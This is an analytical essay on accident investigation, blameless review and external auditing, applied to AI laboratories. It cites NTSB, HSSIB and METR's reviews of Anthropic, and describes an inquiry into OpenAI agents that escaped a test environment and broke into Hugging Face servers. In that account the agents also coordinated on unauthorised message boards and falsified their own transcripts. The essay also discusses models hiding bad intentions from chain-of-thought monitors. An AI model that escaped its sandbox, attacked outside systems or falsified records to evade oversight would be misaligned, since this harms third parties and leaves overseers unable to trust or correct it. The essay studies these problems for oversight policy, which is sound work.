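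Defenders of the party system also argue that because every party has a conflict of interest, the rival interests balance out. This is a good argument when several parties can see the same evidence. After the Washington collision, the Army had good reason to challenge any misleading claim by the FAA, and the controllers' union had reason to challenge both. But the argument is weak when only one company has the evidence, as Boeing did with its fuel tank study. An inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in would have involved both situations. Investigators could have used Hugging Face's logs to check OpenAI's account of what happened on Hugging Face's servers, but the logs would have been little help in checking its account of what its own staff had known and discussed beforehand.

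### Rules that replace collegial trust

Three legal rules replace the employer's promise not to punish. One protects the investigators' conclusions, another protects witnesses' statements, and the third protects the people who report.

The U.S. Code bars any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report from being admitted as evidence or used in a civil action for damages arising from the accident. A company or an employee can therefore help the NTSB without its report being used against them in such a case.

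The bar does not cover an individual investigator's factual report, according to Signature Resolution (2025), a publication from a company that provides mediation and arbitration. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) separates this report from the board's own, which contains the probable cause. A claimant can use the facts that an investigator recorded but has to prove the cause with her own experts, who cannot simply borrow the board's reasoning. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which the court struck both the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that depended on it.

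Cockpit recordings have separate legal protection. The NTSB may publish the parts of a transcript that it considers relevant, but a claimant who wants the rest must persuade a judge that a fair trial requires it.

The bar on using NTSB reports in damages suits protects large companies as well as witnesses. In *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 1991), the claimants wanted to show the jury the NTSB's report on an airliner crash, and General Electric and United Airlines asked the judge to exclude it. But the bar covers only damages suits, so it does not, for example, stop an employer from dismissing a controller after reading the board's findings.

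A no-blame investigation also does not stop anyone from suing. In a case brought by the family of a passenger on the jet, the US government admitted in December 2025, a month before the board's vote, that the helicopter crew's decisions were a cause of the accident. It also admitted that a controller had not complied with an FAA order, but denied that this caused the crash. The safety investigation and the lawsuit thus proceeded in parallel, much as Annex 13 intends.

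The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) was designed to investigate risks to patients in England. The MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the health services safety investigations body*, from an organisation that defends doctors, explains that HSSIB can compel health workers to cooperate and in return must keep what they provide confidential, in a "safe space". Penningtons' *Contrasting the duty of candour and the safe space* describes both the stronger powers and the confidentiality protection as changes from HSSIB's predecessor.

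The *Health and Care Act 2022* defines protected material broadly, as any information, document, equipment or other item that HSSIB holds for its investigations and that meets certain further conditions. HSSIB's *Sharing information* lists narrower exceptions for disclosures that address safety risks, serve an investigation, relate to the investigation or prosecution of offences, or follow an order of the High Court. The court can order disclosure only if the interests of justice outweigh the risks of deterring people from giving information to investigators and of making health care harder to improve. Medical Protection's *What does 'safe space' mean for safety investigations in the NHS?* also lists evidence of serious misconduct as an exception.

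HSSIB's finished reports are also protected, and the protection is wider than the American bar. According to a University of Birmingham commentary on the Bill, courts may not admit the reports in civil or criminal proceedings, and employment tribunals and professional regulators may not use them, unless the High Court allows it. A nurse therefore has some assurance that her employer will not use the report against her.

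The secrecy also disadvantages patients. In *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, a solicitor at the law firm HJA objects that it extends to the person whose treatment the investigators examined. Her client had asked for documents about her own case shortly before the Act became law. The solicitor writes that her client had an arguable right to them then, but that the Act changed this. Parliament had alternatives to this secrecy. About 1,000 maternity investigations a year fall outside the safe space, and investigators write those reports for the hospital trust and the family.

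*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* covers the reporting of safety events in civil aviation, most of which never lead to a full accident investigation. Its Article 16 bars employers from penalising staff for what they or a colleague have reported. This is closer to the promise an employer makes in a blameless review than the other two rules are. The article also requires each aviation organisation to consult its staff representatives and then adopt internal rules that put just culture into practice.

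The protection has two exceptions, which the United Kingdom has kept in its own version of the article, *Protection of the information source*. One is wilful misconduct. The other is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", together with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Carelessness alone does not meet that description. However, someone still has to decide whether an exception applies, and a frightened employee cannot be sure of that decision before she reports.

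### Which parts of blamelessness carry over

The non-punitive purpose of blameless review is the feature that carries over best to independent investigation. An independent investigator can adopt it as fully as a colleague can, and Annex 13 makes it an international standard for aviation accident investigations.

The Danish figures suggest that fear suppresses reports, but the Washington investigation shows that people may not report hazards even when they have little fear of punishment. The NTSB found a generally non-punitive climate in the Army units concerned, where front-line staff felt comfortable raising safety concerns with their superiors. Yet pilots in the brigade submitted no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the collision. The NTSB could not establish why, but it cited research in which pilots mention fear, the effort of filing a report and doubts that it will change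 anything.

Independent investigators can presume good faith only in a weaker form, because they have to check what a colleague would take for granted. The NTSB checked whether the pilots and controllers were qualified, medically fit and had slept enough, and found no problems. It also found no sign of alcohol or drugs in the controllers, but with less confidence than it wanted. The FAA's air traffic organisation had tested them late for drugs and had not tested them for alcohol, which broke federal rules. Reviewers who assumed from the start that everyone had acted properly might never have asked about the tests.

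NTSB investigations still include some peer review. The NTSB has its own specialists, and the parties bring in people who do the work every day, but the parties' people leave before the analysis. The investigators then need another way to judge whether a comparable person would have made the same error, which is Reason's substitution test. In the Washington case they used research. One study found that expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect an abnormal event, depending on the event, so a controller who takes half a minute to spot a developing conflict is not unusually slow.

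An independent body lacks an internal review's authority to assign repairs. Only the FAA could move the helicopter route, and only the Army could change its pilot training. The party system partly makes up for this, because the organisations that must make the repairs follow the evidence as it comes in. The AP reported that the FAA took steps to address the main concerns soon after the crash and made some of the changes permanent a week before the board's vote.

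### An honest mistake

The NTSB plainly described the mistakes the tower controller made that night. He did not tell the jet's crew about the helicopter. When the two aircraft converged, he did not issue a standard safety alert, which could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision.

*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, which Homendy (2026) gave to a Senate committee, devotes much more of its analysis to explaining these mistakes. The controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, though the tower could have split the two jobs between separate people. He told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" earlier in the evening with ten aircraft. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had twelve. The helicopter crew had said they could see the jet and would keep clear of it. Pilots routinely gave this assurance and it normally worked, so he had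 little reason to expect trouble while he dealt with other aircraft.

The investigators then asked why one person was doing both jobs. The tower had enough staff that night to split the jobs between two people, but the supervisor had not done so. An earlier change to the tower's procedures had removed the requirement to record when and why the two positions were combined, which made the supervisor less likely to stop and consider the risk. The NTSB recommended again requiring a written record of when and why positions are combined, limiting how long supervisors can work without relief, and giving them a tool for assessing risk.

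This is Allspaw's second story, and outsiders produced it. An independent investigation can evidently handle an honest mistake as well as a good internal review can. But this one took a year and a large staff, so few organisations would want one for every outage.

### A manager who overrode a warning for commercial reasons

An independent body can question a manager to whom internal reviewers might have to report, and it can publish what it learns. Its findings should include any commercial motive behind the manager's decisions. Leaving the motive out to avoid blame would make the investigation worse at preventing accidents, because a fix that doesn't address the commercial pressure on her would leave the next manager under the same pressure.

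The Washington findings are similar to this case. Controllers at the airport had recommended moving the helicopter route away from the runway approach. In 2023 the FAA rejected a regional supervisor's request to reduce traffic at the airport. The NTSB linked the overreliance on visual separation to the aim of moving traffic efficiently, and listed airline scheduling as a contributing factor. The FAA is a public agency and makes no profit, but the pressure to fit in more flights had much the same effect as a sales target.

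A no-blame investigation cannot settle what should happen to the manager. The exception in the EU regulation, which removes protection from someone who disregards an obvious risk, is a reasonable test for those who have to decide. She should keep her protection if she misjudged an ambiguous warning, but may lose it if she had clear evidence of serious danger and went ahead to meet a launch date. The investigators can establish which warning she had and when she read it, and leave the judgement to her employer, a regulator or a court. However, the rules in the previous sections may keep their report, or her statement, out of those proceedings, and a court might then have to establish the same facts again.

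### Deliberate concealment

Blameless review offers witnesses protection in exchange for candour, so its reasoning fails when a witness conceals something. An independent investigator is better placed than a trusting colleague to discover the concealment, provided she has records that the witness does not control. In Washington, investigators had cockpit recorders, radar data and tower audio, which did not depend on anyone's honesty. After TWA 800, the NTSB had no independent record of what Boeing had studied and had to rely on Boeing's answer.

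The legal protections mostly stop applying when someone lies to hide a known danger, as they should. Such a lie would probably count as wilful misconduct under the EU regulation, and HSSIB can pass on evidence of an offence. The text of the American bar has no such exception, but the bar does not prevent a prosecution. Keeping penalties for concealment also strengthens the protection for honest mistakes, because witnesses then have more to fear from hiding an error than from admitting it.

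How investigators should treat concealment depends on when it happened. If a company hid a fault before an accident, that may have helped to cause it, and the investigators should treat it as a contributing factor. Lying afterwards did not cause the accident, but it obstructs the inquiry. Someone other than the investigators has to deal with that, because witnesses will soon start bringing lawyers if the investigators can also prosecute them.

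### Whether the Washington findings were blameless

At the board's meeting in January 2026, board member Michael Graham said that the systems around individuals had set them up for failure, and that the board was not there "to place blame on any individual or any organization". His colleague Todd Inman attributed the collision to systemic problems in several organisations. Homendy was much harsher, calling the accident "100% preventable" and the decades of inaction on visual separation "shameful". Bloomberg (2026) quotes her as saying that "entire organizations" failed to act on data they already had and to heed repeated recommendations.

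The findings were probably still blameless by the standard of Annex 13, since the board did not determine liability or propose to punish anyone. It had to report that the FAA ignored warnings because that was one of the causes. The NTSB's press release on the vote, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), makes the same criticism in neutral language, saying that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters and did not take timely corrective action.

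"Shameful" goes further, because it is a moral judgement and does not explain the cause. In her statement on the final report, Homendy points out that the recommendations are voluntary and remain "simply words on a page" unless someone acts on them, so public condemnation is one of the few ways she can put pressure on the FAA. Her use of it means that Graham's disclaimer holds much better for individuals than for organisations.

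The term "no-blame" is not entirely accurate even for individuals. The board found that the supervisor's "complacency" and long time on duty had probably contributed to his reduced alertness, and that the assistant controller should have been watching the aircraft instead of writing notes. Homendy, the board's chair, wrote that human error in a complex system "isn't a cause; it's a consequence", but the board listed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear as a cause. These statements conflict if taken literally, but are consistent if she means that errors have causes of their own.

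An independent investigation can mostly avoid blaming individuals while openly criticising the organisations that employed them. The NTSB can do this because Congress gave it the task, and neither the FAA nor the Army can take it away. Researchers who study an AI laboratory's incident at the laboratory's request do not have that protection. If they used a word like "shameful", the laboratory could deny them access to the next incident.

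## External audit

Auditors do not have to wait for an accident, so they can find a weakness before it harms anyone. But they mostly check for things that someone thought of in advance, and the company they audit usually chooses and pays them.

### The parts of an audit

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), an audit can check whether an organisation meets stated criteria and whether its statements about itself are accurate.

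An audit has four parts. The *criteria* are the requirements the auditor checks the company against. The *evidence* is what she examines, such as records, test results and interviews. The *opinion* is her written conclusion. The *level of assurance* is how confident she is in that conclusion, which depends largely on how much she verified herself instead of taking the company's word for it.

An investigator starts with an event rather than a list of criteria, and asks why it happened, even if the answer is something no rule covered. The procedures at the Washington tower no longer required a record of why one controller was doing two jobs, so an auditor would not have found a record missing, but the NTSB's investigators still asked for the reason.

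### Passing an audit and still having the incident

Suppose a laboratory's policy requires its on-call staff to assess every security alert within an hour and record their decision with a reason. An auditor samples 50 alerts and finds a prompt, sensible record for each. One record concerns agents that got around a restriction in a test environment. The staff let the test continue, which complied with the policy because the policy has no rule for when someone must stop a test. The laboratory passes its audit two weeks before the agents break into another company's servers.

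This is close to what happened at OpenAI after the alert of 27 June. A better auditor would have criticised the policy as well as checking that staff followed it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice, and to set some of the criteria themselves. That would help, but best practice in a new field may not yet cover the next kind of failure.

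An audit can also catch a weakness that no incident has exposed. In 2025, Anthropic argued in a report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotaging people's work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. Some concerned the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which Anthropic monitors for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may still have them but learn to leave them out.

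Anthropic first said that its training had put only negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. No one would have had reason to ask in a blameless review or an accident investigation, because nothing had gone wrong.

Audit and investigation are harder to tell apart when an incident prompts the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose extra audits after serious incidents and major changes, and want every audit to state the assumptions behind its conclusions, so that a conclusion lapses when one of its main assumptions stops being true. An auditor who had accepted that OpenAI's test environment was isolated would have had to withdraw that opinion once the agents reached the internet. She would not have needed to know how they got out, which would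 be for investigators to establish.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Auditors have a reason to be lenient if they want a company to hire them again, and a company that wants a good report can look for a lenient auditor. Honest auditors may then lose business to dishonest ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" in AI if auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. They believe this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

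In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

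### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and placed about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
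3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers call these visits *back-checks*.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

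The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of these plants, but did not use the results to monitor or reward anyone. They could then compare reported and measured pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports were unreliable. For particulate matter, a type of air pollution, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

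The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where it had been assigned at random and paid centrally, so the drop was not simply due to better auditors joining the new system. But some false reporting continued. For particulate matter, auditors in the new system still put 39% of plants just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

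About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

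The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones. The researchers explain this by how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in less than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant exceeded ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore changed the behaviour of the plants most likely to face these penalties.

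The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee without back-checks would let auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. With back-checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win business. The study lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude.

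### From factories to AI laboratories

Duflo and colleagues believe the basic conflict of interest exists in every market for outside auditors, but they warn that the effects they measured may not apply in other sectors. For AI, the situation before the experiment may be as instructive as the experiment itself. Gujarat had already tried requiring qualifications, rotating auditors and threatening to decertify them, yet auditors still falsely reported compliance in almost three in ten readings.

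Back-checks would be the hardest part to copy. A factory's emissions have a legal limit, and two competent technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. No instrument can check a claim such as "the risk of sabotage is very low". A second team could repeat some of the first team's tests on the same version of a model, which would expose an auditor who had invented results. But two honest auditors could still disagree about how worrying the same results were. Cutting one auditor's pay for disagreeing with the other would encourage both to say what they expected the other to say.

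Random assignment would be easier, but it requires a pool of qualified auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most capable AI. Each new auditor would also need time to learn how a laboratory works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better where getting to know a client is expensive.

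Central payment would remove only part of an AI auditor's dependence on the laboratory. Plants in Gujarat risked closure if they failed to submit an audit, whereas AI laboratories have mostly let assessors in voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors may avoid findings that could lead laboratories to deny them access to future models. They list several ways of paying auditors that need research, including payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy, but don't recommend a particular one. Insurers have reason to want accurate reports, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk.

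### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the best-documented outside assessments of an AI laboratory's safety claims. For the sabotage report, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, a critique by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests, and written and spoken answers to questions. Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions in the public version, and METR found them reasonable. This gave readers some assurance that Anthropic was not using them to hide a weakness in its argument.

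METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic was overconfident in places. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals out of something like instinct, without writing anything incriminating in its chain of thought, so Anthropic's tests might miss the problem. METR considered this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities.

METR was also unable to verify many things. One important question was how much more capable Opus 4 could be than an earlier Claude model. Anthropic estimated the increase in effective computing power behind the newer model, but METR could not directly check the estimates. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to its list of assumptions, to find out whether they would give the same ones, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies,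 but one interview is a weak check on a whole company. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, so outside readers have to trust its judgement of them.

The published review lists three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report in the meantime. Fixing these problems is good for safety, but it makes the published review less useful for judging how careful Anthropic was before anyone checked its work.

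METR dealt with this better in its next review, which covered part of Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. It published its review of the version it first received alongside an updated review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The part it reviewed argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

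METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A good audit opinion should keep these two judgements separate, because a laboratory can be right about a risk without having shown it, and if its methods are poor it may be wrong about the next model.

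These reviews lack some features of a full audit. METR judged the clarity and strength of Anthropic's argument without an outside standard for how low the risk had to be or what evidence would be enough. The reviews were voluntary, and METR could not make Anthropic act on them. Anthropic did revise the sabotage report, but a less cooperative company could have ignored the criticism or never invited METR.

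### Levels of assurance

The claim that "an outside expert reviewed our model" could mean three weeks of testing or three years of inspection. To make the difference clear, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table uses their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
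|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | A model's responses, with its safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internal workings of key systems, sample logs, records of decisions, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
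| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus the computer hardware and unannounced inspections of buildings | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a general minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. METR's review of the sabotage report had some features of AAL-2, such as access to unredacted documents, but METR relied on Anthropic's statements for much of what it could not check, as is typical of AAL-1.

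The levels help in judging what an audit might have found at OpenAI before July 2026. An AAL-1 audit of one of its public products would probably have missed the danger, because the break-in began in an internal test. At AAL-2, auditors read records of how staff escalate problems and interview staff about how they make decisions in practice. If staff had no clear rule for stopping a test, the auditors might have noticed, provided they had sampled that team. Auditors at AAL-3 would review major decisions as the company made them, including exceptions to safety rules, so they would have had a good chance of questioning the decision to run the test with some safeguards switched off.

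AAL-3 requires something like *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a laboratory continuously instead of visiting once a year. For AAL-3, the four outside evaluators with access to OpenAI's models and systems would also need funding from a source other than OpenAI and the authority to examine any area of concern.

Several contributors to the proposal have an interest in its adoption, because they work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, and such organisations would gain work if audits became normal. But the paper openly describes what audits cannot detect, even at the highest level, and its description of AAL-1 does not make that level sound attractive.

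### The Illinois audit law

Illinois made audits compulsory for the largest developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. California and New York had already imposed transparency, safety and reporting duties on large developers, but neither state required an independent annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Both ask developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent external evaluations, but only if they can find qualified assessors, according to Brundage and colleagues.

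The audit rule applies from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's client guide, explains that the rule covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Each year, an auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act.

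Developers will write many of the audit criteria themselves. The Illinois General Assembly's bill requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The Act specifies the subjects that the framework must cover, such as how the company responds to serious incidents, but the company decides much of the detail. A developer with a vague framework may find it easier to pass an audit than one that made precise promises. The Act also focuses mainly on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall well below that threshold, so a developer could comply fully without doing much to prevent one.

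The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. According to Latham & Watkins, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including access to people with technical expertise in the safety of these models. These rules are sensible but resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat. A developer that cannot pay more for a favourable report can still hire a different auditor the next year. The Act, as the firm describes it, has no random assignment, central fund or back-checks.

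The market may not correct this on its own. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to qualify at first, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience. Auditors can be stricter when they are scarce, and Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in a market with few firms. But they add that American experience shows reputation is not enough without a regulator watching. Very few developers will meet the revenue threshold, so an auditor that loses one client may struggle to replace it. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. This would add some of the supervision that back-checks provided in Gujarat.

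Auditors in Illinois will have a right to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. This improves on voluntary access, but the developer may make them read documents on its premises and stop them from copying material or taking notes. Those restrictions could make it difficult to defend a critical finding that the developer disputes.

The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the Act, give the reasons for them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. The developer keeps the full report and, within 30 days of receiving it, must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. By Latham & Watkins' account,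 therefore, even the officials who enforce the Act do not automatically receive the full text. The Act does not appear to require the auditor to vouch for the redactions, as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage report.

Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the Act, by bringing a civil action. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat cleaned up because an accurate report could lead the regulator to cut off their electricity. The Illinois fines are unlikely to put the same pressure on a large laboratory. A laboratory might still lose customers over a bad report, particularly governments and large companies that need evidence of safety before they buy. How much they learn will depend partly on what the laboratory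 redacts.

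## Independence and the terms of access

A laboratory has leverage over an auditor it pays. It can also have leverage over investigators it does not pay, because it decides whether they get access and on what terms.

Independence is an investigator's freedom from the party she examines. Five questions help to test it:

1. Who sets the scope, meaning the questions, dates and systems that the investigator may examine?
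2. Who selects the evidence?
3. Who pays?
4. Who controls publication?
5. Does the investigator need the examined party's goodwill to get future work?

The NTSB does well on most of these. It decided for itself what to investigate after the Washington collision, it is funded from a public budget, its board votes on reports in public, and it does not need an invitation from the FAA to investigate the next crash. It is weaker on access to evidence, since Boeing withheld the fuel tank study from it.

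Outside researchers who investigate an AI laboratory have much less to rely on. The inquiry that METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in is a good case to examine, because the researchers described their terms in unusual detail.

### Seven questions about the agents

OpenAI and METR agreed the terms on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI's staff had traced the attack to their own agents. According to METR, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood were to answer seven questions: which models took part and whether OpenAI used them only for testing; what instructions the agents had; what they did and in what order; how they reasoned; whether they tried to conceal their actions; whether they worked together; and whether the hacking test had contributed to their behaviour.

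METR had published its view of what such an inquiry should cover the day before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Six of the seven agreed questions closely match ones METR had proposed, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about the test. The agreement left out three of METR's other questions: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and might correct it. It also left out how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were.

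The researchers investigated the agents much more than the company, and none of the seven questions was about why anyone at OpenAI made a particular decision. The dates the company set for the inquiry, 26 June to 13 July, included both the advice on 27 June to let the test continue and the decision on 7 July to resume it, but the researchers had no mandate to examine either.

OpenAI said it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to the software at the centre of the incident on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside the scope. The dates also excluded activity that OpenAI had described publicly. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

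The scope was narrow partly because three people could not have investigated everything in a few days. But lack of time does not explain why staff decisions were left out, since interviewing the people who had been on call would have taken far less time than analysing more than a thousand transcripts.

### How the evidence grew

OpenAI at first invited the researchers for two days. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 others and the full contents of the agents' main message board, though the board data arrived late on the last day. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data was.

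Two days later they sent OpenAI a proposal for a much wider set of data. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI accepted because collecting the data would have taken substantial extra time.

The gaps were large. On their second visit, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the researchers back a third time and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had. It had selected the transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

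| Visit | Transcripts available | How complete they were |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, about 285 by the end | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |

The extra data changed the researchers' account. They learned only on the third visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying entries in their own transcripts. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. A report based on the two days that OpenAI first offered would have missed both findings.

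OpenAI's staff made the first selection of transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. This was a sensible way to find the agents that mattered most, and it does not look like an attempt to mislead, but it left out most of the activity. The researchers could measure how much was missing because they could check the transcripts against a second source, the message board. An investigator who receives only one set of records from a company has no such check, even if the company is honest.

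Some limits on METR's access remained to the end. OpenAI had blocked access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. METR therefore could not run the model to see how it would behave in slightly different conditions. METR could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not retrieve it directly. OpenAI assured METR that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and METR saw no sign that it had. METR also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, mainly about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had compiled the data.

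The evidence also had problems that the terms of access did not cause. The agents had falsified some of the records, and there was so much material that the researchers had to delegate most of the analysis to an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR lists both as limitations and expects that the analysis contains errors it has not found.

### Money and permission

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. This is METR's usual arrangement. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its work, but AI companies have given it access and tokens for evaluations, research and engineering.

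The $400,000 in credits probably gave OpenAI little influence. In August, METR announced that donors had committed around $71 million to it in the previous six months, and the credits equal about 0.6% of that.

The researchers depended more on OpenAI's permission than on its money. The safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with hacking hindered the analysis until OpenAI provided a version with them switched off. OpenAI also raised the researchers' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An investigator with a public budget could have paid for her own credits, but she would still have needed OpenAI's consent for both changes.

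### Six drafts and a redaction right

A redaction right is the examined party's power to remove information from a report before publication. OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry. OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public.

OpenAI used this right to remove some context about how it had trained and used the research model, and to limit METR to 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' chains of thought. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases.

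METR states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes a redaction. This usefully tells readers whether anything that matters is missing, but it covers only conclusions on the seven questions. How the research model acquired its habits was not one of them, so OpenAI could remove details of the model's training without affecting any conclusion METR was allowed to reach.

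METR also submitted six drafts to OpenAI between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI commented in four rounds. In response, METR corrected errors but also changed the structure, emphasis and tone. Many of these changes may have been improvements, but a reader of the final text cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher without OpenAI's comments.

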